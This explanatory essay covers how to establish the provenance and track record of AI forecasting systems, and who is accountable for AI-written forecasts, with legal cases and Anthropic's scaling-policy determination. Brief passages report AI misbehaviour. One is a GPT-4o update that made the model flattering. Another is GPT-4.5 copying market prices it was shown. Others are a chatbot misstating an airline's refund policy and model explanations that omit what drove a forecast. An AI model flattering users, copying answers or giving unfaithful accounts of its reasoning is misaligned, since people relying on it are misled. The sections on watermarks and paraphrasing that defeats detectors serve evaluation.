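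The bots' names don't identify the prompt, which includes the advice that good forecasters favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That advice is sensible for questions about treaties and elections, but it could lower every forecast on questions about AI benchmarks. Deleting it might change a bot's forecasts of AI progress considerably without changing the bot's name.

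Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding raises a bot's score as much as about nine months of model progress. In its Fall 2025 tournament, the top five scaffolded bots beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question, while new models were raising scores by about 0.9 points a month. That lead equals 6 to 12 months of progress, and nine is the middle of the range. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because luck usually helps bots finish in the top five. Even if the true figure is half that, two systems built on the same model can differ as much as two models released several months apart. Metaculus also surveyed 39 of the tournament's bot makers and concluded that scaffolding matters much more once everyone uses a leading model.

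A forecasting product's track record belongs to the whole combination of model version, scaffold, prompts, data sources and human operator. Some leaderboards hold most of these parts fixed to compare models. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes a leaderboard that runs every major model on one prompt, alongside tournaments for developers' own bots. The leaderboard can show which model to build on, but not how well a company's finished product forecasts.

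### Silent updates and retired models

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too flattering. An analyst who asked ChatGPT for advice that week might have found it unusually likely to endorse her first guess, and her notes wouldn't have shown why, because the model's name stayed the same.

Developers can protect themselves against some of these changes by requesting a dated snapshot, which gives them the same version of a model every time. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists a snapshot, gpt-4.5-preview-2025-02-27, alongside the general name gpt-4.5-preview, which the company can point at a newer version. But a snapshot fixes only the model, and in the test by Tao and colleagues, changing the search service alone moved one model's Brier score by up to 0.043. An operator can look for silent changes by rerunning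 a fixed set of old questions, with saved evidence, every week. Answers vary somewhat from run to run, so she should compare averages over several runs.

Companies also retire models, sometimes before anyone has finished scoring them. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company removed GPT-4.5 from its developer service on 14 July 2025. In October, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that GPT-4.5 was the most accurate model on ForecastBench. The result was valid, but developers could no longer get forecasts from the model through that service.

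GreeneiBot2, which won the Spring 2026 bot tournament, has a similar problem. Its maker says it uses GPT-5 to search the web and to read screenshots of the pages that will settle a question. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, along with o3, the model in Metaculus's fourth-best simple bot. GPT-5.1, the model in the best simple bot, is due to be shut down on 1 April 2027. OpenAI previously recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5 and now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol, so two operators who followed its advice a few months apart would now have different systems.

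OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for most models, though it may give only two weeks for previews. During that time an operator can run the old and new versions on the same questions, and she learns something before any of them resolve. If p is the old forecast, p′ the new one and x the outcome, then

|(p′ − x)² − (p − x)²| ≤ 2 × |p′ − p|

If the old and new versions' forecasts differ by an average of one percentage point, the average Brier score can't change by more than 0.02. If they differ by an average of ten points, the old version's record may be a poor guide to the new version's accuracy, and the operator has to wait for outcomes.

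### How an unchanged system ages

A forecasting system can become less accurate even when every part of it stays the same, because the model's knowledge gets older. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, tested eight models on 31,510 questions that language models had written from daily news between 2020 and 2024. Average accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 64.7% at the start of the period to 50.7% at the end, a relative decline of 21.55%. On multiple-choice questions it fell from 58.3% to 51.7%, a relative decline of 11.33%.

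These figures overstate how fast forecasting skill declines. The models' known knowledge cutoffs range from September 2021 to July 2024, so many of the early questions were about events in their training data, and part of the decline comes from the models no longer being able to recall the answers. Dai and colleagues also counted refusals as wrong answers. Mixtral-8x7B refused so often that its accuracy on true-or-false questions in 2024 was 36%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

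Searching for recent news improved accuracy but didn't remove the decline. Even when the researchers supplied the article that contained the answer, most models did worse on newer articles than on older ones. Dai and colleagues think the models' general knowledge had become outdated, although newer questions might also have been harder. Outdated knowledge could be a serious handicap in forecasts of AI progress. A model whose training data ends in 2024 can look up this week's leaderboard, but its estimate of how much progress is normal in six months may still date from 2024.

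A score also becomes a worse guide as the questions change. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) sorted benchmark questions by date and used models' earlier scores to predict their later ones. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled when the earlier score was 12 months old instead of one. Using only the latest month's score cut the error by 45% compared with averaging all past months. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on recent questions about scientific citations but better on recent questions about the news.

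None of these benchmarks involved forecasting, and forecasting records are usually too short for an evaluator to discard most of the data. A Metaculus season provides about 100 shared questions. With the standard deviation of 0.15 from the earlier examples, the average difference between two forecasters' Brier scores has a standard error of 0.015 over one season and half that over four. An evaluator should give recent questions more weight, but the latest season alone will mostly show noise.

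### A person who overrides the bot once in ten

Suppose an operator publishes her bot's forecasts on 90 of 100 questions and substitutes her own on the other ten. The bot's average Brier score on the 90 is 0.12. On the ten, her forecasts average 0.30, while the bot's discarded forecasts would have averaged 0.50.

| Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Published record, with ten overrides | 0.138 |
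| Bot alone on all 100 questions | 0.158 |

Her few corrections improved the score by 0.020, so a customer who buys the bot alone will get worse forecasts. Rare overrides can matter this much because people tend to step in when a forecast looks absurd, and absurd forecasts cause the largest errors. To separate her contribution from the bot's, she has to save both the bot's forecast and the final one every time.

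Metaculus bans human overrides in its bot tournaments. Its 2024 rules also bar a bot's maker from previewing the bot's forecasts on open questions and then adjusting the bot. Otherwise, she could change the prompt until the bot gave the forecasts she wanted, without typing a number herself. The rules do allow her to start the bot by hand each day and to let it read other people's public forecasts.

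Human track records can also reflect help from models. Metaculus's general competition rules (2025) let people use AI tools as long as the forecasts they submit reflect their own decisions. A person's strong record since then may therefore be partly due to the model she consulted, and her accuracy may change when she switches models.

### How selective reporting creates a record

If 100 people each guess the results of 20 coin flips, one of them will probably look talented. The chance that a particular person gets 15 or more right is 2.07%. The chance that at least one of the 100 does is

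1 − (1 − 0.0207)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 88%

If only that person publishes her results, readers see a forecaster who was right at least 75% of the time, and the calculation for a single guesser makes luck look unlikely. The correct calculation uses the number of people who tried, so Dominus had to correct for 527 entries before judging whether any had beaten the market.

The simplest check is to ask a new set of questions. The lucky guesser has a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right again, while a skilled forecaster will usually do well a second time.

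Forecasters can also be selective about which questions they answer. In Metaculus's Spring 2026 tournament, the bot futuresearch had an average score high enough for the top five but answered only 51 of the 297 questions. It came 41st because Metaculus ranks bots by total points. It may have answered so few for an innocent reason, such as a late start. The average alone doesn't show whether a forecaster was selective, so a record should list the questions that the forecaster skipped.

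### Multiple and anonymous entries

A team that enters several systems can get a top score by luck. Suppose three equally good systems each answer 100 questions, with the same standard deviation of 0.15 as before. On average, the best scorer of the three will look about 0.013 better than it is. With ten systems, the figure is 0.023. Systems from one team often make similar forecasts, which reduces the effect. A correlation of 0.75 between their scores halves it.

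Competitions differ in how they treat multiple entries from the same person or team. Metaculus allowed one bot per person or team in 2024. Its *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* limited each user to one bot that could win prizes, and Preseen had two bots in the top five that season. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the company Torchcast held the top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July 2026.

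Multiple entries do no harm if everyone can see all of them. Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots in the spring and published the whole ranking, so readers can take into account that the top bot was the best of 65.

Anonymity makes it harder to allow for how many entries a company made. ForecastBench lets teams enter without giving their names, and in July one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. That is evidence that somebody built an accurate system, but if a company later says the entry was its own, readers won't know how many other anonymous entries it had. Readers also can't learn much about how an anonymous entry works. Dominus found that 67% of the forecasts from an anonymous system called red-lizard were within half a percentage point of the market price, but couldn't tell whether the system had copied the price.

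Forecasters can stay anonymous to the public without causing this problem. Metaculus lists its ten professionals as Pro A to Pro J, but it chose them before the questions resolved and published results for all ten. A benchmark could require every anonymous team to register its identity with the organiser, who would reveal either all of a team's entries or none.

### Proving when someone made a forecast

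The time, the author and the process are separate claims, and proof of one is not proof of the others. Time is the easiest to prove, even for a forecaster who wants to keep the forecast secret until the question resolves. A company might want this for a forecast about its own unreleased model. It can use a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short fingerprint. For the OSWorld-Verified question, it would work like this:

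1. The forecaster writes down the full forecast, "80% that the best published score reaches 83% by 30 June 2026", and adds a long random value.
2. She runs this text through a hash function such as SHA-256, which returns a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing even one character of the text would produce a completely different fingerprint.
3. She publishes the fingerprint somewhere that gives it a date she can't alter, such as a public archive run by someone else.
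4. After the question resolves, she publishes the text and the random value. Anyone can run them through the same function and check that the fingerprints match.

The random value keeps the forecast secret. Without it, a reader who guessed the wording could compute the fingerprints of all 101 whole-percent forecasts from 0% to 100% and see which one matched. A 128-bit random value has about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, too many to try.

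Publishing a hash of a forecast shows that the text existed by the publication date, provided nobody can find a second text with the same hash. For a forecast about 2035, the forecaster should register the file again with a newer hash function if the old one starts to look weak.

Publishing a fingerprint of each forecast doesn't stop a forecaster from revealing only her successes. She can publish two fingerprints for every question, one for a forecast of 0% and one for 100%, and later reveal only the forecast that turned out right. With 20 fingerprints for ten questions, she could show a perfect record in which every forecast predated the outcome.

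To prevent this, a registry has to limit each forecaster to one fingerprint per question and penalise unrevealed forecasts severely. If it treats an unrevealed forecast as 50%, for a Brier score of 0.25, someone who guesses 0% or 100% on coin flips and reveals only the correct guesses will average 0.125, half the score of an honest forecaster who says 50%. Hiding a forecast never helps if each unrevealed one gets the worst score, 1.

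A public registry publishes every forecast, so nobody can withdraw a bad one after the outcome. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe their benchmark's procedure in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. The organisers release 500 questions at midnight UTC, teams upload their forecasts within 24 hours, and the organisers publish every forecast set a day later. But readers have to trust the organisers' clock and files, and competitors can see the forecasts while the questions are still open. A forecaster who distrusts the organisers can publish a cryptographic hash of her file elsewhere before the deadline.

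### Proving who made it, and how

A forecaster can prove authorship by digitally signing the file with a private key that only she holds, and anyone can check the signature with her public key. If each entry in her log contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, she can't remove an old forecast from the middle without breaking the chain. Readers still need to have seen an earlier copy of the log, since otherwise she could rebuild all of it without the failed forecasts.

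A signature proves that someone with the signing key approved the forecast, but not that the signer came up with the number. If an analyst copies a probability of 0.8 from a chatbot and signs it, the signature is just as valid as if she had spent a week on the question.

A model's provider could supply better evidence by signing each output together with the model version, the input and the time. The signature would show that a particular model answered 80%, for example, but not how many times the operator had asked. If five runs gave 55%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 85%, the operator could publish whichever answer she preferred, with a genuine signature attached. To reveal that selection, the provider would have to sign a log of all five runs.

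The organiser can also run the system. This is the preferred method in FUTURE-TS, a small benchmark for software that predicts time series such as prices or temperatures. Developers submit a script, and the organisers run it on an isolated machine without internet access and record the times and a fingerprint of the predictions. Developers who run their own software and report the results can enter only the public practice tier.

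A sealed run is strong evidence of how the software produced its predictions, but weaker evidence of what the model learned beforehand, because developers declare their own training cutoff and a reviewer checks only that the dates are plausible. The method also suits small programs better than language-model forecasters. FUTURE-TS allows two minutes of processor time and no network, while most AI forecasters need web search and models that run on another company's computers.

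Metaculus requires bot makers to publish their reasoning with every forecast, share their code or a description of the bot, and let Metaculus inspect the code. Readers still often depend on the maker's word. For example, Metaculus repeats the maker's description of GreeneiBot2 but doesn't claim that anything in it explains why the bot won. Published reasoning is also weak evidence of how a forecast was made, since Li and colleagues found that a model's explanation can leave out knowledge that improved its forecast.

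### Content credentials and watermarks

Content Credentials are signed records, attached to a file, of who created it and how software changed it. A report's credential could show that a chatbot edited the text on 3 May. If a journalist retypes the forecast or a colleague pastes it into an email, the copy usually lacks the credential, so a missing credential doesn't show whether a model was involved.

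A watermark is part of the text itself. In a simple version, the provider uses a secret key to mark half of the vocabulary as favoured, and the model chooses favoured words slightly more often than it otherwise would. Only someone with the key can count the favoured words. Ordinary text of 200 words has about 100 of them. If the model raises the share to 65%, the text has about 130, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts.

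Counting the words a watermark favours works poorly on short or edited text. A watermarked forecast of 20 words would have about 13 favoured words instead of 10, but ordinary text has at least that many 13% of the time. A forecast of just "80%" is too short to carry a watermark. If an editor replaces half the words in a watermarked 200-word text, the count falls to about 115, which about 2% of unwatermarked texts would reach by chance.

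### What AI-text detectors can tell

Detectors look for statistical patterns that are more common in machine-written text. They don't need the provider's help, but they miss some machine-written text and wrongly flag some human-written text. If 20% of an organisation's 1,000 reports are machine-written, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will miss 20 machine-written reports and wrongly flag 40 others.

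| Reports | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 200 | 180 |
| Human-written | 800 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 220 |

Of the 220 flagged reports, 180 are machine-written, so 82% of the flags are correct. Forty people would still face a false accusation. If only 5% of the reports were machine-written, fewer than half of the same detector's flags would be correct.

If people edit the machine-written reports and the detection rate falls to 45%, the detector misses 110 of the 200, and the share of correct flags falls to 69%. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 that did much worse. By the company's own figures, it caught 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. At those rates, only 42% of the flags in the example would be correct. OpenAI withdrew the detector six months later. In the same year, researchers led by Kalpesh Krishna found that automatic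 paraphrasing cut another detector's detection rate from 70% to about 5%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. These results are too old to show how well detectors work on text from today's models. Anyone who relies on a detector needs recent error rates for similar documents, including edited ones.

Detectors are more useful for large collections than for single documents. If a detector flags 22% of the reports and the error rates above are right, the machine-written share is (0.22 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 20%, although nobody knows exactly which reports those are. Thomas and colleagues used a detector this way on two large collections of web pages and found that the estimated probability of machine-written text was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose sharply.

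Even a perfect detector couldn't tell readers where a forecast's number came from:

| Who chose the 80% | Who wrote the text | A perfect detector's result |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Analyst | Human |
| Analyst | Chatbot | Machine |
| Forecasting system | Analyst | Human |
| Forecasting system | Chatbot | Machine |

An organisation that used an AI-text detector to sort its forecasts into human and model-generated ones would misclassify a forecast that an analyst worked on for a week and then had a chatbot write up. It would also misclassify one whose number an analyst copied from a chatbot and explained in her own words.

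### Past accuracy and the next forecast

Establishing a forecaster's past accuracy takes only trustworthy dates and a complete record. Suppose a stranger with only one account on a public registry answers 300 questions about AI capabilities before the outcomes are known, skips none and beats the market by a clear margin. The account's past accuracy is established even if nobody knows whether it belongs to a person, a bot or a team of both.

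But relying on the account's next forecast assumes that whatever produced the first 300 is still in use and suits the new question. On 26 of 122 market questions, for example, GPT-4.5 submitted exactly the market price it had seen, and half of all its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the price, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. It did score well on those questions, but that score is a poor guide to how it would do on questions with no price to copy.

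A simple calculation shows how much of a record survives a change of version. Let n be the number of questions in the old record, σ the standard deviation of the score across questions, and τ the typical size of the change in average score that an update causes, for better or worse. The old record then tells an evaluator as much about the new version as this many questions answered by the new version itself:

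n / (1 + nτ²/σ²)

ForecastBench scores improved by 0.03 between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. If an update could shift a model's score by about that much in either direction (τ = 0.03), and scores on individual questions have a standard deviation σ of 0.15, then 300 questions answered before the update are worth only 23 answered after it. A longer record hardly helps, because its value can't exceed σ²/τ², or 25 new questions. If the update is minor and τ is 0.005, the same 300 questions are worth 225. Without provenance, an evaluator doesn't know which figure applies, or even whether there was an update.

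A forecasting service's track record may be useful even to people who don't know which model made the latest forecast, as with weather services. A service with a long record has been through many updates, so its record partly measures how well the company manages them. The same could be true of a forecasting company that has stayed accurate through ten versions. Relying on such a record requires knowing that the same company still runs the service and that its future updates will resemble past ones. The new questions must also resemble the old ones.

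### A minimum provenance record

Most of what an evaluator needs fits on one page. FUTURE-TS requires a training cutoff, the date when the developer froze the model, the time when the platform received the predictions, and a fingerprint of them. Its software rejects entries whose dates are in an impossible order. A forecaster built on a language model needs a few more entries, because search results and people can also change the number. Here is how a record might look if the analyst had registered her OSWorld-Verified forecast in April 2026:

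| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and resolution rule | Best score published by developers reaches 83% by 30 June 2026 |
| Published forecast | 75% |
| Time received | 20 April 2026, 14:05 UTC, by the registry's clock |
| Model version and training cutoff | gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, September 2024 |
| Scaffold and prompts | Version 3.2, with a fingerprint of the code and prompts |
| Evidence | Saved copies of the 40 pages that the system read |
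| Runs and how they combine | Five runs, mean |
| Human part | Analyst's first estimate 60%, system 80%, analyst chose 75% |
| Editing | Chatbot revised the explanation only |
| Other entries by the same team | None |
| Signature | Analyst's key |

The registry can confirm the time and the fingerprints, and a provider's signed log could confirm the model version and the number of runs. Readers have to trust the analyst about her first estimate, unless she registered it before consulting the system, and about the absence of other entries, unless the registry checks identities. A record should mark which entries someone else has verified, so that readers don't give her own statements the same weight. Marking those statements as hers also makes her accountable if one is false.

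A company can keep such a record without revealing its prompts by registering a fingerprint of the code and prompts with every forecast. Readers can then see when anything changed without seeing what it was. Even a corrected typo changes the fingerprint, so the company should also add a note describing each change and compare the old and new versions on the same questions. An auditor who has seen the private files can confirm that the note is accurate.

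## Who answers for a forecast a model wrote or revised

A signed provenance record identifies who approved a forecast, but readers may also want to know who will answer for it. Suppose a forecasting system gives an event an 80% chance, and the analyst publishes that forecast under her own name. A client postpones a project because of it, the event doesn't happen, and the client loses money. If the client asks who is responsible, the question could mean any of four things.

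| Question | Answer in this example |
|---|---|
| What caused the forecast? | The system produced the number, and the analyst decided to publish it |
| Who can explain it? | The analyst, if she read the system's reasons and checked them |
| Whose reputation suffers? | The analyst's, her employer's and perhaps that of the company that sells the system |
| Who is legally liable? | Possibly her employer, depending on the contract and on whether anyone was careless |

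Forecasts of 80% should fail one time in five, so a single miss doesn't show that anyone did anything wrong. The client can fairly ask how the analyst arrived at the number, whether she was honest about where it came from, and how her similar forecasts have turned out.

### Why the publisher usually answers

The standard argument for holding the publisher accountable has two premises and a conclusion:

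1. To be accountable for a forecast, someone must be able to give reasons for it and bear the consequences if it was careless or dishonest.
2. A language model can't do this.
3. Therefore, the person or organisation that publishes the forecast is accountable for it.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises academic journals, applies similar reasoning to research papers. It holds that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for the work, and that the human authors are fully responsible even for the parts a tool produced (COPE, 2023).

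The conclusion follows only if we also assume that somebody must answer for every published forecast. Otherwise, it could be that nobody is accountable. The publisher is a reasonable choice because it decided to publish, could have checked the forecast first, and benefits when readers trust it. Holding the publisher accountable doesn't excuse others, such as a company that makes false claims about the accuracy of a forecasting system it sells.

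The first premise is too strong for some forecasts. Prediction market prices come without reasons, yet anyone can score them. If a forecast resolves next month, a good track record may be more useful than a good explanation. But a forecast about 2035 can't be scored yet, so readers have mostly its reasons to examine.

One objection to the second premise is that models do give reasons, often at greater length than people. But Li and colleagues found that a model's explanation can leave out knowledge that improved its forecast. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people, too, often can't report what influenced their judgements. The more important difference between people and models is that a person can be questioned years later about what she wrote and held to it, while a company may have retired the model by then.

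Retraining a model on its scores resembles holding it accountable because it serves one purpose of accountability, which is to improve later forecasts. But it doesn't compensate anyone who relied on an earlier one. The developer also decides whether to retrain the model and which score to use, so the model's improvement depends on choices the developer has to answer for.

Models can also trade with real money. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. If the bets had failed, whoever put up the $35 would have lost it. Someone could give a bot its own fund to pay for its mistakes, but a $1,000 fund would cover only 1% of a $100,000 loss, and after that the bot would have no money at stake.

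This could change if legislators gave AI systems a legal status similar to that of companies, which aren't human but can own property and be sued. The part of the second premise about consequences might then no longer hold. The publisher would still have to answer for its own decision to pass the forecast on.

### How accountability affects judgement

Making a person answer for a forecast is more useful if it also makes the forecast better. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters, has studied how accountability affects judgment since the 1980s. In a 1983 experiment, he had people read the evidence in a criminal case and judge whether the defendant was guilty. People who didn't have to justify their verdicts gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Telling people before they read the evidence that they would have to justify their verdicts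 removed this effect, but telling them afterward did not.

In a 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. It works best when people learn of it before they form an opinion, and when the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and hasn't revealed its own view. People tend to shift towards what they know the audience wants to hear, and to defend positions they have already committed to.

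The review also favoured holding people accountable for how they reached a judgement (process accountability) over holding them accountable for whether it was right (outcome accountability). Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues later tested both in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), randomly assigning more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Forecasters who answered for outcomes were more accurate than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for process were better at sharing useful knowledge. Combining the two kept some of the benefits of each.

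These experiments tested people who made their own judgements. A person who only approves a model's number is closer to the participants in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Those participants did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. People who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer mistakes from relying on the aid.

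The 1983 result suggests that an analyst should know she is accountable, and record her own estimate, before she sees the model's number. Otherwise, she may just defend a number she has already accepted. She also needs enough time to check each forecast properly. If she has to approve 500 in an eight-hour day, she has less than a minute for each, which is too little however responsible she feels.

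The way an employer assigns blame can also discourage an analyst from publishing what she believes. Suppose the system gives 80% and she believes 60%. The Brier score gives her a reason to publish 60%. But if her employer excuses every miss that matches the system and blames her for every miss after an override, her safest choice is to approve 80%. Her signature is then on a forecast that doesn't reflect her judgement. Scoring her number and the system's on every question, as described earlier, would remove her incentive to defer to the system.

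An employer can't hold an analyst accountable for the outcome of a distant forecast, since she may have left her job long before 2035. The employer can still ask whether she considered the alternatives and recorded her reasons. The tournament results don't show how well this works for distant forecasts, because the tournament's forecasters received feedback within months.

### Rules for authors and bot makers

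Journals have the most developed rules on machine-written text. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* bars authors from listing or citing an AI tool as an author and makes people responsible for checking its output. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, everyone named as an author should approve the final manuscript and be able to take public responsibility for the work. An analyst who never read a chatbot's final edit of her forecast wouldn't meet that standard.

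COPE adds that AI tools can't declare conflicts of interest, because they aren't legal entities. A person therefore has to declare any conflict that a tool introduces.

Both bodies also require disclosure. COPE asks authors to state in the methods section which tool they used and how, and the ICMJE asks users to disclose the tool and its purpose. For a forecast, "We used ChatGPT in preparing this report" is too vague because it doesn't show who chose the probability. A clearer disclosure would be "The analyst chose 75% after a forecasting system gave 80%, and a chatbot edited the explanation."

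These rules don't bind newsletters and blogs, where many AI forecasts appear. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), an article about an AI company's forecast of its own progress, has both Zinner and "Beacon Bot" in its byline. Readers can tell from the bot's name that a machine took part, but not whether it researched the article, wrote it or corrected the spelling. If they find an error, they still have to raise it with Zinner or the newsletter.

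The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires anyone who uses AI to generate text that informs the public on matters of public interest to disclose this. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This is a sensible way to decide who answers for the text, but a reviewed report can contain a model-generated forecast without any label, so readers may not be able to tell where a number came from.

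Forecasting platforms handle responsibility through accounts. Metaculus bans human overrides in its bot tournaments, but each bot that competes for a prize has a maker who can win money or lose eligibility, and who therefore has a reason to fix a faulty bot. On ForecastBench, anyone can score an anonymous team's forecasts, but readers have nobody to ask for an explanation.

### A wrong answer from an airline's chatbot

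After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 in total, applied within the 90 days, and didn't get the refund.

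In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada denied liability for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

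This was a small-claims ruling in British Columbia, and Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision. It also concerned a refund policy, which Air Canada controlled and could have looked up. To win a claim of negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care
- the information was untrue, inaccurate or misleading
- the airline was negligent in giving it
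- Moffatt reasonably relied on it
- this reliance caused a loss

A client who sues over a failed capability forecast would have difficulty with the second and third points. A forecast of 80% may have been accurate even if the event doesn't happen, and a careful forecaster will often be on the wrong side of 50%. The client would have a better case if the publisher had misstated a fact, for example by advertising a track record that belonged to an older version of the system, or by attributing the 80% to a team of analysts when nobody had looked at it.

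The tribunal also rejected Air Canada's argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site. A forecasting service therefore shouldn't count on a disclaimer on a separate page. A warning next to the forecast would protect the service better, because it would weaken a reader's claim to have reasonably relied on the number.

### Deloitte's partial refund

Organisations can face consequences without a lawsuit. The Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises people on welfare. After the government published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found references to research that doesn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would refund part of the fee. A corrected version of the report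 disclosed that the firm had used a language model through Microsoft's Azure service. The department that commissioned the report said the substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

Deloitte repaid the money because it had sold the report, and nobody seems to have treated the model as responsible. The case sets no legal precedent because no court ruled on it, and the report wasn't a forecast.

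The case is still useful for forecasts because the errors were in the references, which a reader could check immediately. A client who buys a report on what AI will be able to do in 2035 can't check the predictions for years, but can check within a day whether the cited benchmark results and papers exist. If they don't, the client has good reason to reject the work, even if the predictions turn out to be right.

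### What US law asks a company to know

Companies often make public forecasts about their own business, and investors sometimes sue when these prove wrong. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor, a set of conditions under which a company isn't liable to investors for a forward-looking statement. According to *The Statutory Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* (Rosen, 2007), the company is protected if it labelled the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful cautions, if the statement was immaterial, or if the investors fail to prove that the speaker actually knew it was false.

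FindLaw's *Application Of The Safe Harbor For Forward-Looking Statements* (1999) describes a federal appeals court ruling on a corporate spokesperson's forecasts. The court held that investors couldn't sue over the forecasts without specifically alleging that the speaker actually knew they were false, so alleging carelessness wasn't enough.

This standard fits a human forecast fairly well. An executive who believes a product has a 30% chance of being ready by June and tells investors 80% has knowingly misled them. It isn't obvious whose knowledge counts when a model writes the forecast. For a company's statements, the legal test is what the executive officer who made or approved them knew. A model isn't an officer, so investors would have to prove what the officer knew. An officer who approves a model's 80% without reading anything about it may know less than one who studies it and finds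 a problem, and therefore be safer under this rule.

Good records would narrow that gap. Suppose a company runs its system five times, logs answers from 55% to 85%, and tells investors that "our system forecasts 85%". If the officer who approved the statement had seen all five results, the log would be strong evidence that she knew the statement was misleading. If she had seen only the 85%, investors would have a weaker case against her, even though the same people chose the number in both cases.

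Many courts and commentators treat meaningful cautionary language as a complete defence whatever the speaker knew, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has argued that courts should consider what the company knew about past facts. A warning that "actual results may differ" gives investors very little information about a model-generated forecast. It would be more useful to disclose, for example, that the company replaced the model in May and that the published track record predates the change.

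Older rules suit machine-written forecasts better. Under the SEC's Rule 175, a forecast in a company's filing is fraudulent only if the company made it without a reasonable basis or in bad faith. An officer who never asked whether the model had any forecasting skill would struggle to show a reasonable basis. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court similarly held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares, can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about how it formed that opinion. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never consulted a lawyer. A company that writes "We believe AI will reach this milestone by 2028" could mislead investors in the same way if it merely copied a chatbot's answer.

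The U.S. Code excludes from the 1995 safe harbor statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The law professor Rose, in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*, finds it unsurprising that companies don't share their projections in IPOs. Companies making forecasts in an IPO can still rely on Rule 175 and on the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which courts consider whether warnings made a forecast harmless. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) explains that both private and public companies can use the doctrine, provided the speaker did not intend to deceive investors.

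### Anthropic's forecast of its own acceleration

A forecast of AI progress in an IPO filing recently had formal consequences. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy. Mediafax's *Anthropic pune frână lansării modelelor avansate de AI* reports that the company's shares began trading nine days later. According to Zinner, Anthropic based its statement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading.

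The relevant part of the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. A doubling means as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. If normal progress multiplies a model's effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubled progress multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81. The company must compare the new rate both with the rate it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest rate it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. The threshold is met if the company will "observe or expect" such a doubling.

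When it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, run ambitious security projects, assess its models' behaviour systematically, and publish reports that outside experts review. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but doesn't commit to adopting them on its own. The forecast therefore affects what the company does, although Anthropic wrote the threshold, decides when it has met it and chooses the measures.

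The filing doesn't meet the standards for a scoreable forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic doesn't identify the future models, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. The filing also gives no probability. The determination requires only that Anthropic expect a doubling, so slow progress later would show that the expectation was wrong, but not that the determination was false when the company made it. An investor challenging the statement would have to argue that Anthropic didn't really expect the doubling, lacked a reasonable basis for it, or left out something important.

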